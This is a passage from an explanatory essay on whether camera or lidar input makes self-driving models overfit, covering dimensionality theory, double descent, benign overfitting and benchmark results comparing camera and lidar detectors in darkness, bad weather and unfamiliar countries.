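Waymo adds an independent layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer resembles Koopman's checker, but Koopman wanted conventional software, while Waymo describes its layer as AI-based. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, which Elluswamy's team does not use.

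### The factual disagreements

Input dimension is the most surprising of them, because nobody in these statements argues that lidar helps by giving the network fewer numbers to process. Waymo adds lidar and radar to its cameras, so its network receives more numbers than it would from the cameras alone. If a larger input always made a model overfit more, these sensors would have made Waymo's overfitting worse. Dolgov argues for lidar because it provides information that the images lack. Elluswamy blames the size of the input for spurious correlations. Whether he is right depends on how networks behave when the input grows but the task stays the same, which researchers can test without settling which company has the better car.

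They can also measure how well each kind of model performs in unfamiliar conditions. Elluswamy points to Chinese roads that were not in his network's training data, and Dolgov to dust and darkness. A new country changes what the scene contains, while darkness reduces what the camera records. A fair comparison would train camera and lidar models on the same drives and then test both in new places, in bad weather and at night.

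Resolving the dispute over data requires knowing how many kinds of dangerous event there are, how often each occurs, and how reliably retraining teaches the network to handle one after a fleet has found it. No company has published these numbers in full. Tesla's plan works if its triggers catch most of the important kinds and the network generalizes from them to the others. Under Koopman's second set of numbers, the plan would barely improve the car. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz would add that the design matters too, because a network that also learns to detect objects should need fewer examples of each event.

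The value of redundant sensors depends on the failures they prevent. If cameras and lidar usually miss different people, combining them should help a great deal, provided the software can tell which sensor is right. If they miss the same people, or if false alarms from one sensor regularly override correct readings from the other, Musk's objection is stronger. The pets that limit Tesla's robotaxis at night would be a useful test. Engineers could check whether the animals are visible in the raw camera recordings. If they are, better training might be enough to detect them, as Elluswamy believes. If they aren't, the car needs better cameras, more light or another sensor.

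## Does a higher-dimensional input make a model overfit more?

Elluswamy worries that a network with billions of inputs will learn false links between what the cameras show and what the driver does. An input's dimension is the number of values it contains. For images, high dimension seems to do little harm by itself. A model needs more data when those values can vary in more independent ways, and when it has to keep working after conditions change.

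### Counting the inputs

Elluswamy calculates his two billion tokens mainly from the number of pixels in 30 seconds of video. Seven cameras recording 36 frames a second at 5 megapixels produce 37.8 billion pixels in that time. Making one token from each patch of 5 by 5 pixels would give about 1.5 billion tokens. He rounds this up to two billion to include other inputs, such as the planned route, the car's motion and sound. These inputs are much smaller, with 30 seconds of sound at 48,000 samples a second adding fewer than 1.5 million values. An eighth camera, which some Teslas have, would raise the 1.5 billion to 1.7 billion.

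The same calculation for a lidar gives a much smaller number. Hesai's *OT128 User Manual* (2026) describes a sensor with 128 laser channels that returns at most 3,456,000 points a second, if one echo is counted per pulse. The sensor outputs a distance, a horizontal angle and a reflectivity for each point.

| In 30 seconds | Seven cameras | One 128-channel lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 37.8 billion pixels | 104 million points |
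| Values per reading | 3 (colours) | 3 |
| Values in total | 113 billion | 311 million |

The cameras produce about 365 times as many values as the lidar, but that ratio is shrinking as lidars improve. Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*, the data sheet for an earlier 128-channel model, lists 5.2 million points a second. Ouster's *OS1* lists 10.4 million for the current version, which also adds colour. The cameras record about 120 pixels for every point from the current version. Nobody seems to expect doubling the number of points to make the new lidar overfit more.

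The number of tokens also depends on how engineers divide the image into patches. With single-pixel patches, Tesla's video would become 37.8 billion tokens but contain no new information. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, tested how smaller patches affect accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy kept improving down to single-pixel patches, which turned each image into 50,176 tokens, compared with 196 for the usual 16-by-16 patches. The classifiers therefore benefited from a 256-fold increase in tokens, even though the pixels were the same.

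### The curse of dimensionality

There is a serious theoretical reason to worry that higher-dimensional inputs increase overfitting. A method that assumes little about the relation between inputs and outputs has to rely on similar cases in its training data, and these become scarce as the dimension $d$ grows. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cube, which has $2^d$ corners in $d$ dimensions. Measuring a function once at each corner takes 4 measurements in two dimensions and about a million in twenty.

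A standard result in statistics makes this precise. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $s$ the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it before it becomes erratic. On the hardest function of that smoothness, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Halving the error therefore requires $2^{(2s+d)/(2s)}$ times as much data. With $s=1$, that is 4 times as much in two dimensions and 2,048 times as much in twenty.

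The formula is correct, but the number of pixels must be the wrong $d$ to use in it. A photograph from ImageNet at the usual size has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. If $d$ were 150,528, halving the error would require multiplying the data by a number with more than 22,000 digits. For a lidar recording with 311 million values, the multiplier would be far larger. No network could then learn from either sensor, yet networks learn to classify photographs from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class.

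### Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels

Suppose a fixed camera films one car on a straight road in steady light. Each frame has millions of values, but the car's position determines all of them, so the frames vary in only one way. If the sun's height also changes, they vary in two ways. The number of independent ways in which real inputs vary is their intrinsic dimension.

Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between images. In a $d$-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so in a high-dimensional set the tenth-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. Let $D_j$ be the distance from an image to its $j$th-nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours, the estimate $\hat d$ for that image satisfies

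$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\ln\frac{D_k}{D_1}+\ln\frac{D_k}{D_2}+\dots+\ln\frac{D_k}{D_{k-1}}\right)$$

Averaged over many images, the estimated dimension was 7 to 13 for handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites later measurements in which each class of image has its own low dimension, so a collection of photographs is more like many thin sheets than a single sheet.

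These estimates are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested their method on pictures of dogs from a generator whose number of free inputs they controlled. The method worked reasonably well up to about 16 inputs, but its estimates for both 64 and 128 inputs were between 20 and 32, so they didn't distinguish the two cases. Estimates for CIFAR-10 from other methods range from 7 to 96. Still, even if the true figure for ImageNet were twenty times the highest estimate, it would be less than 1% of the number of values in the image.

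In the experiment most relevant to the argument about cameras, the researchers used the generator to vary intrinsic dimension and image size separately. They trained a standard classifier to tell two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, apart until it fitted every training picture, and measured how the error on new pictures fell as they added data. First they kept the pictures at 32 by 32 pixels and gave the generator 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. The classifier needed more examples each time the number of free inputs rose. Then they kept 128 free inputs and resized the pictures from 16 by 16 up to 256 by 256 pixels. The number of values per picture grew 256-fold, from 768 to 196,608, but the amount of data needed hardly changed.

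The larger pictures contained no new independent variation, since the same 128 inputs determined every pixel. A better camera on a real street, however, also picks up leaves, scratches and distant signs. The experiment therefore rules out harm from the number of values alone, but it doesn't show whether this extra detail does harm.

Two further experiments suggest that classifiers need more training examples when images vary in more ways. Pope and colleagues replaced pixels in CIFAR-10 images with random noise, which left the number of values per image unchanged. As they increased the noise, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose from about 25 to more than 130, and classifiers mostly needed more data. The noise also hid part of each picture, so some of the extra difficulty may come from lost information. In the other experiment, they successively added changes of size, position, rotation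 and slant to images of printed letters. Overall, the classifiers needed more examples as these changes accumulated, even though none of them altered which letter was shown.

Image generators show the same pattern. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) compares generators trained on 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of intrinsic dimension 10 or 100. The generators did much better on the pictures with intrinsic dimension 10, and the gap widened slightly as the number of training pictures grew.

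Even at a low intrinsic dimension of $d=40$, the worst-case formula with $s=1$ requires about two million times as much data to halve the error. Networks do far better, so the functions they learn must be easier than the worst case. If $s$ were 10, for example, eight times as much data would halve the error.

### Dimension depends on the task as well as the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, use intrinsic dimension to explain how quickly networks improve as they grow. Suppose a network with $N$ adjustable weights divides a $d$-dimensional space into about $N$ small cubes and fits a straight-line approximation inside each. The side of a cube is then $N^{-1/d}$. A straight-line approximation misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to the side squared, so the squared error shrinks like

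$$N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the error takes 4 times as many weights at $d=8$ and about 1,000 times as many at $d=40$. To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate functions that depended on between 2 and 19 of their 20 inputs. They measured $d$ from the activity in each network's last hidden layer, and it closely matched the value implied by the rate of improvement. Small image classifiers also fitted the prediction. For a language model, the rate of improvement implied a dimension of 53 but the measured value was at least 90, so the result agrees with the theory only as a bound. The theory applies to adding weights when data are unlimited, though Sharma and Kaplan note that networks often improve at a similar rate with more data.

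Sharma and Kaplan measured $d$ inside trained networks, so it reflects what the task requires. A network that only has to detect pedestrians can discard the colour of the sky, if it has learned from its training data that the sky doesn't matter. They also found that a task made of separate parts is about as hard as its hardest part. When they added a function of three inputs to a function of six others, the error fell at the rate for six inputs, not nine. A crowded street with thirty pedestrians may therefore be no harder to learn than its most difficult pedestrian, as long as the network can detect each one separately. This supports Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's case for dividing up the driving task. Planning is harder to divide, because whether a car can pull out depends on several road users at once.

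### More inputs can reduce variance

The argument about cameras is that more inputs raise variance, the amount by which predictions would change with a different training set. We can calculate this effect exactly in linear regression. Suppose $y=\beta\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. We fit $d$ weights to $n=1{,}000$ examples.

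If $d$ is below $n-1$, the variance is $d/(n-d-1)$ and the bias is zero. If $d$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, also reaches if it starts from zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that the error from fitting noise is then $n/(d-n-1)$. The model also fails to learn a fraction $1-n/d$ of the signal, because 1,000 examples cannot determine 5,000 weights. In the table, the total signal strength, $\|\beta\|^2$, is 1.

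| Inputs ($d$) | Error from fitting noise | Signal not learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 900 inputs, the examples barely determine the weights, so small amounts of noise produce very large weights. With 5,000, the perfect fit with the smallest weights can spread the noise over many weights, so little of it affects any new prediction. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, called double descent, in which test error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as a model grows. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found it both in plain regression and in regression on inputs passed through a layer of random network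 units. Belkin and colleagues report from the same work that a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak in test error.

In the last row, the model with 100,000 inputs scores 1.00, the same as a model that always predicts zero, so it has almost no variance and has learned almost nothing. The error from the unlearned signal is mostly bias. At 5,000 inputs, 0.64 of the 0.80 is bias. The other 0.16 is variance, which arises because different training sets reveal different parts of the signal. Too many inputs can ruin a linear model, but far beyond the peak the damage is mainly bias, and five such models trained on different drives would mostly agree with one another.

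Whether more inputs help depends on how useful each one is. Belkin and colleagues calculate the expected error for a case with 100 available inputs, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.04. If the signal is spread over all the inputs and nobody knows which to choose, using all 100 gives an error of 0.67, lower than any random selection of up to 40. If a few inputs carry most of the signal and can be picked in order of usefulness, the best 14 give an error of about 0.12. A laser measurement of distance resembles one of those well-chosen inputs. This is a better argument for lidar than the size of its output, and it applies equally to cars that also have cameras.

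Linear regression also differs from a convolutional network in that it needs another weight for each new input. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so enlarging the image adds no filter weights. In driving, NVIDIA found that models with three cameras did no worse than models with one.

### When fitting noise is harmless

A perfect fit to noisy data can still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They sort the directions in which the inputs vary from strongest to weakest, with variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and separate $k$ strong directions from the weak remainder. Up to a constant factor, the error from fitting noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is

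$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}$$

When the weak directions are all equally weak, $R$ is the number of them. With 1,000 examples, 50 strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001, the bracket is $0.05+0.1=0.15$. With 100,000 weak directions, it falls to $0.05+0.01=0.06$. The extra dimensions help because the model can fit the noise along them with little effect on its predictions. In this setting, overfitting is benign only if the weak directions far outnumber the examples.

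That protection lasts only while the inputs vary little along the weak directions, because the error along a direction is proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. Suppose low sun strengthened patterns that hardly appeared in training, multiplying the variance of the weak directions by 100. Their contribution to the error would rise from 0.01 to 1, even though the weights had not changed and an ordinary test would not have detected the problem. High-dimensional inputs could therefore cause rare failures through variance, as critics of cameras fear, but whether this happens in real networks has to be measured.

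Theory cannot settle whether a higher-dimensional input makes a model overfit more, because most of it covers linear models. Bartlett and colleagues write that their theorems do not apply directly to deep networks. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that a perfect fit to the training data generally leaves a lasting excess error when the true relation is not linear in the inputs. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (2025) describes benign overfitting as far less well understood outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) found that overfitting with the same fitting method can be benign for normally distributed data and harmful for other data, or the reverse.

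### Measured variance in image networks

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured the variance of real image classifiers. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two halves, trained a network on each half and compared the predictions. They repeated this with three random splits and with networks from an eighth of the normal width to four times it. As the networks became wider, variance first rose and then fell, while bias fell steadily. Variance was small compared with bias, so total error fell. Double descent appeared only when they replaced some of the training labels with random ones.

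They then tested the same networks on CIFAR10-C, a version of the test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Both bias and variance increased, but most of the added error was bias, meaning that networks trained on different pictures tended to make the same mistakes on the damaged ones. If driving networks behave the same way in fog, little of the added error comes from chance patterns in a particular training set, and the hidden variance that linear theory allows accounts for only a minor part of that error.

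This evidence is limited because the pictures have only 32 by 32 pixels, and Yang and colleagues varied the size of the networks but not of the pictures. Their bias term also includes noise, so if blur removed the information needed to recognize an object, the resulting errors would count as bias. Recognizing a damaged but familiar picture is also a different test from recognizing an unfamiliar object, such as a trailer with a shape new to the network. Even so, the results are direct evidence about variance in networks, and they go against the claim that images cause failures in new conditions mainly by raising variance.

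Deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance, and their total error was usually lower. An engineer who treated every failure on damaged pictures as overfitting and chose a smaller network would probably have increased the error.

### Staying right when every value shifts

The best evidence that input dimension matters concerns robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning, and that the difference grows with the raw dimension of the input.

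Their model has two classes. Each of the $d$ values in an input is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of roughly $d^{1/4}$. One value reveals almost nothing about the class, but many together identify it. A single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with 99% accuracy, using the example's values as the weights.

Now let an opponent shift every value by up to $\varepsilon$. The correct class contributes about $d$ to the classifier's score. The weights, which come from one noisy example, have a typical size of $d^{1/4}$, so the opponent can subtract roughly $\varepsilon\,d\cdot d^{1/4}$ by shifting every value in the worst direction. That defeats the classifier once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so a robust classifier needs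 about

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples. Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. If the raw counts from the start of this section were the right dimensions, the camera network would need about 19 times as much data as the lidar network, since $\sqrt{365}\approx 19$.

The result also covers a worst-case change in conditions that nobody has tailored to the network, because the proof uses one fixed shift for each class. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist small shifts fitted its training pictures perfectly even under attack. On new pictures it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this severe sample overfitting.

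This model is still far from real driving conditions. It gives each value independent noise, whereas neighbouring pixels are often nearly copies of each other. Fog and low sun change many pixels at once, but not in the direction that harms the network most. Schmidt and colleagues' second model also shows that dimension alone does not determine how much data robustness requires. In that model, every value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of the two before classifying it removes the need for extra data without reducing the dimension.

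Low intrinsic dimension does not eliminate this problem either. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarizes an argument that when images occupy a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, many directions point off the sheet. Training data contain little information about those directions, so small changes along them can push an input across the boundary between classes. The extra pixels may therefore be harmless on ordinary images but still allow failures on unusual ones.

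### More detail means more shortcuts

A related problem, illustrated by Elluswamy's example of shaking branches, is that a richer input contains more features that might coincide with braking by chance. Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of features matters.

Suppose a training set has only 20 clips of a rare event. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present half the time will match the driver's braking in all 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. An input with a million such features, all independent, would therefore contain one perfect false cue on average. With 365 times fewer features, a perfect false cue would appear in only about one in 380 training sets of that size. A richer input is therefore riskier when examples are few, as they are in the long tail. But each extra clip halves the expected number of false cues, so nine more clips would make up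 for the 365-fold difference.

This calculation assumes a network searches every feature evenly and has no prior training. A network that has already learned from millions of ordinary clips what makes drivers brake is less likely to choose the branches.

Chance also cannot explain a false cue that persists through thousands of clips. If branches were shaking in all of them, there would have to be a common cause, such as the clips perhaps all coming from one windy region. More clips from that region would not remove the correlation, so the developers would need clips from calmer places. Networks trained on different samples from the windy region would all learn the same false cue, so the resulting error would be bias.

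### What differs between the sensors

Images contain more shortcuts of this lasting kind because a camera records things that ordinary lidar does not. A pixel's brightness depends on the lighting as well as the surface, so a parked car looks different at noon, at dusk and under a street lamp. The car may also be any colour or have a picture printed on it. A camera network has to learn that none of this changes what the object is or where it stands. Pope and colleagues' letters suggest that each such source of irrelevant variation increases the number of examples needed.

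The distances a lidar measures barely change between noon and midnight, but rain adds irrelevant variation, and so does the way points become sparser with distance. New colour lidars will bring back some of the variation in lighting and paint, although a network can still rely on the distances.

The camera network also has to infer depth, and a learned cue such as the usual size of a car may fail on an unusual vehicle.

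Neither difference comes from the number of pixels. If engineers shrank the camera images until they had no more values than the lidar scan, discarding more than 99% of the original values, the network would still have to cope with shadows and paint. It would also still have to infer depth, but from blurrier images in which distant pedestrians had disappeared. A driving test at the University of Tartu kept the two inputs the same size, so it can show how much these differences matter on the road.

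## How camera and lidar models compare outside their training conditions

In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) ran the Tartu test on the gravel tracks of Rally Estonia, which are narrow, winding and hard even for human drivers. They trained two copies of a small network to steer a Lexus, one from camera images and one from lidar. Their lidar, a 128-channel Ouster, can output an image in which each pixel records distance, echo intensity and ambient infrared light. They cropped the camera and lidar images to the same 90-degree view ahead and shrank the camera image to the lidar image's size. Each input then had 258 by 66 pixels with three values per pixel, or 51,084 numbers, so input dimension cannot explain any difference in the driving.

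The network was a lightly modified PilotNet, an early NVIDIA design that turns an image into a steering angle. It learned to imitate a human driver from about 460 km of daylight driving recorded between May and October 2021. Tampuu and colleagues trained it three times for each sensor. They tested each version on a 4.3 km stretch of track, in both directions, at 80% of a human driver's speed, and counted how often the safety driver had to take over the steering. They left out junctions and oncoming traffic. The training drives did not include this stretch, but the researchers used recordings of it to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly improved the results for both sensors.

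| Metres per intervention | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen track, familiar weather | 4,232; 2,091; 1,199 | 4,221; 4,233; 2,811 |
| Test track included in training | 2,830 | no interventions in 8,437 m |
| Night | left the road at once | 1,027; 2,792 |
| Snow | left the road at once | 425; 364; 226 |

In familiar weather, the sensors performed about equally well. Over 25 km each, the camera networks needed 13 interventions and the lidar networks needed 7. If the sensors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The conditions also differed, because the lidar runs took place in November 2021 and the camera runs in May 2022. For that reason, Tampuu declines to claim that lidar was better in a blog post also titled *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*.

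The researchers then trained one more network for each sensor, with the test track included in the training data. The lidar network needed no interventions, and the camera network needed three, about as many as before. Tampuu and colleagues conclude that the lidar network clearly benefited from training on the track. The driving results are weak evidence for this, because one of the lidar networks trained without the track also finished without an intervention when they repeated its test the next day.

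Steering errors on recorded drives are more informative. On recordings of the test track, the ordinary lidar networks were wrong by about 6.0 degrees on average, while the lidar network trained on those same recordings was wrong by 4.0. That difference is a sign of sample overfitting with lidar. The camera network's error fell only from about 6.6 to 6.0 degrees, but this is not comparable to the lidar improvement because the researchers measured it on recordings from the following May, which were not in the network's training set.

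### Night and snow

The training drives contained neither darkness nor snow, and in both conditions the camera networks immediately steered the car off the road. A software error that swapped the red and blue values in the camera images during these runs contributed to the failure. The swap alone does not explain such a complete failure, because the same networks covered 665 to 744 metres per intervention in November daylight with the same error. Still, the experiment does not show how far the camera networks would have driven at night with correct colours. A person can drive the track with dipped headlights, so the night images probably contained enough information for steering. If so, the failure was mostly distributional overfitting.

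Tampuu and colleagues describe lidar's loss of performance at night as minimal, which understates it. The lidar network they tested in the dark needed 11 interventions, compared with 2 over a slightly longer distance (17 km) during two days of daytime testing. Lidar performed much worse in snow, where the three networks needed 75 interventions in 24 km. These were mainly on stretches between open fields, and the networks still drove reasonably well in the forest.

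In tests of the separate lidar channels, a network trained only on echo intensity covered 4,223 metres per intervention, compared with 76 metres for distance alone and 17 for ambient light alone. The full lidar networks were therefore probably steering mostly by an infrared picture of the track, lit by the sensor's own laser. In this experiment, then, lidar's advantage at night came more from its own light source than from measuring distance. Tampuu suspects that snow changed the infrared picture by reflecting the laser differently from gravel and vegetation, so the networks had to rely on distances, which are more useful among trees than in an open field.

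Camera models perform much better in darkness if their training data include it. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested published detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Some of its training drives took place at night. The standard accuracy measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, measured along the ground.

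The four camera detectors lost 49% to 54% of their mAP from day to night, and the three lidar detectors lost 32% to 48%. The best camera detector, BEVFormer, fell from 41.9 to 21.2, and the best lidar detector, CenterPoint, fell from 56.7 to 31.0. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so most of its loss must have a cause other than darkness, perhaps a different mix of objects in the night scenes. That cause probably lowers the camera scores too, so darkness would explain only part of their loss. This agrees with the results of Braun and colleagues, who trained pedestrian detectors separately for day and night and found that most of the gap came from training on the wrong conditions.

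### Simulated weather and sensor faults

Real recordings of bad weather are scarce, so Dong and colleagues also simulated it. They applied 27 kinds of damage, each at up to five strengths, to three standard datasets, and named the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The damage ranges from snow and fog to noisy readings, distorted objects and sensors that have slipped out of alignment. For each kind, they calculated the share of accuracy that a detector loses:

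$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $A$ is the detector's accuracy score. Some kinds of damage affect only one sensor, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing a camera detector's overall average with a lidar detector's.

The table below compares BEVFormer, a camera detector, with CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes-C. The scores are nuScenes detection scores (NDS), which combine mAP with the accuracy of each detected object's position, size, heading and other properties. On undamaged data, CenterPoint scored 15.6 points higher. Both detectors date from 2022 or earlier, and camera detectors have improved considerably since, so the gap is probably smaller today.

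| Kind of damage | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 67.3 |
| Snow | 15.6 (−70%) | 64.9 (−4%) |
| Rain | 38.8 (−25%) | 65.0 (−3%) |
| Fog | 45.4 (−12%) | 58.1 (−14%) |
| Strong sunlight | 51.7 (0%) | 64.4 (−4%) |
| Random noise in the readings | 29.6 (−43%) | 58.1 (−14%) |
| Fast-moving objects | 34.6 (−33%) | 55.5 (−18%) |
| Motion blur | 29.2 (−44%) | does not apply |
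| Part of the field of view missing | not tested | 47.1 (−30%) |
| Errors in correcting for the car's motion | does not apply | 27.7 (−59%) |

Snow, noise and blur lowered the camera detector's score far more than the lidar detector's, while fog lowered both scores by about the same proportion. CenterPoint, the lidar detector, did worst when the car's own motion was estimated slightly wrong, losing more than half its score. A lidar builds up each scan while the car is moving, so software has to shift the points to compensate, and small errors in the estimated motion put them in the wrong places.

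The simulations are too uneven to support Dong and colleagues' strong conclusion that camera-only detectors are extremely vulnerable to damaged images and that lidar is indispensable. nuScenes contains real rain, which provides a check on the simulated rain. The camera detector BEVFormer had an mAP of 41.0 in sunshine, 44.0 in real rain and 25.0 in simulated rain. For the lidar detector CenterPoint, the three figures were 56.0, 54.2 and 56.1. Simulated rain therefore cut BEVFormer's mAP by about 40%, while real rain did not appear to reduce it.

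Dong and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch for cameras. One likely reason is that the detectors had trained on real rain but not on simulated rain. The simulation was also harsh, covering the image with a grey layer and reducing its brightness by 30%. The sunlight test was probably too mild, because it added a sun of at most 70 pixels to images 1,600 pixels wide, and real glare can cover far more.

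KITTI-C shows that a lidar detector can handle cars well in simulated fog but fail on pedestrians and cyclists, a weakness that the nuScenes averages hide. The original KITTI recordings were made in Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear weather and daylight. In simulated fog, the lidar detector PV-RCNN still scored 89.2 on the easiest cars, compared with 92.1 in clear air. On pedestrians it fell from 54.5 to 0.7, and on cyclists from 70.4 to 4.3. The other three lidar detectors tested on pedestrians scored 3.1 or less on them in fog. A pedestrian returns fewer lidar points than a car, so fog may leave too few for the detector to recognize a person. The simulation may also account for part of the drop.

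KITTI-C is much less informative about cameras. Its three camera detectors work from a single image, and even on undamaged images the best scored only 17.9 on the easiest cars. KITTI counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, which is hard to achieve without measured distance. For this reason, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) lowers the requirement to 30% when it scores a camera detector on Waymo's data.

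The same paper starts from faults its researchers had encountered on real vehicles, such as mud on a camera lens. In one recording, two cars stand side by side in the rain. The white car has a normal number of lidar points, but the black car has almost none because it reflected too little laser light back to the sensor. The researchers simulate this by randomly deleting objects' points. Real failures of this kind would instead depend on paint and weather, so a car that repeatedly encounters wet black vehicles would keep missing them.

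Researchers still test robustness on simulated data corruption. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so the uneven treatment of cameras and lidar persists in current comparisons.

### Unfamiliar places

Lidar measures distance accurately, but lidar detectors can still perform far worse when moved to another country. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same detector on each of five datasets and tested each version on the other four. On the easier cars in Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, the version trained on KITTI scored 11.9, while the version trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3.

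The detector had found most of the American cars but drew their boxes too small. The network has to guess the far sides of a car from the cars in its training data, and German cars are smaller on average. The overlap rule turns this into a miss. For a predicted box $P$ and a true box $T$, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{volume}(P\cap T)}{\text{volume}(P\cup T)}$$

Suppose an American pickup is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector places a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres entirely inside it. The overlap is $10.8/18 = 60\%$, so the pickup counts as missed. Seen from above, the overlap is $7.2/10 = 72\%$, and the same detection counts as correct. When Wang and colleagues ignored height and compared the boxes from above, the German detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 45.2.

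They confirmed the explanation by giving every detected car its true size while leaving its position and heading alone. The score of 11.9 became 77.1. They then tried three corrections that a company could use in practice:

| Correction to the German detector | Score on Waymo |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Enlarge every predicted box by the average difference in car size | 16.2 |
| Resize the German training cars to American averages and retrain | 53.3 |
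| Retrain on ten labelled American scenes | 70.9 |
| Train on Waymo from the start | 85.3 |

Enlarging the predicted boxes helped little, probably because the detector had already partly adjusted to the larger cars, so the correction made the boxes too large. Resizing the cars in the training data, along with the lidar points on them, worked much better and required no labels from the United States.

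This is a lidar model overfitting to its training distribution. It is probably also bias, since any sample of drives around Karlsruhe would contain mostly small cars. Ten scenes from the country where the model was tested recovered most of the lost performance.

Testing a camera model on another dataset usually changes the camera as well as the location. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on front-camera video from nuScenes and tested them on the Waymo, Lyft and ONCE datasets. StreamPETR, a widely used detector, scored 28.5 NDS on nuScenes and averaged 12.1 on the other three. Their own detector, MAGneT-3D, fell from 32.9 to 18.6.

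Much of the loss comes from differences in camera optics. A longer focal length enlarges everything in the image, so objects look closer. The front camera has a focal length of 1,266 pixels in nuScenes and 2,059 in Waymo, so a car 50 metres away in a Waymo image is as tall as one 31 metres away in a nuScenes image. A network that had learned to judge distance from size on nuScenes would place the Waymo car 19 metres too close. MAGneT-3D instead predicts the ratio of distance to focal length and multiplies it by the known focal length. When Kotb and colleagues removed this step, the model's average score on the unfamiliar datasets fell from 18.6 to 14.8.

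StreamPETR also missed visible objects near the edges of the image when the camera had a wider view. It starts its search for objects from a set of positions that it learns during training and then keeps fixed. In the ONCE recordings, the labelled objects spread across 92 degrees, but StreamPETR's detections covered only 73, close to the range in its nuScenes training data. MAGneT-3D chooses its starting positions separately for each image, and its detections covered 99 degrees.

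These results suggest that camera detectors transfer less well than lidar detectors, although the two studies used different datasets and scores. Most of the lidar detector's loss came from errors in box size. On KITTI, Wang and colleagues found that lidar detectors trained elsewhere performed about as well as one trained on KITTI once they relaxed the overlap requirement below 40%. Kotb and colleagues used a version of mAP that ignores box size, but the camera detector StreamPETR still fell from 26.5 to 6.0. A box that is a metre too short can cause trouble in a tight gap, but missing the car entirely or placing it many metres away is usually worse.

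### A sensor in a different position

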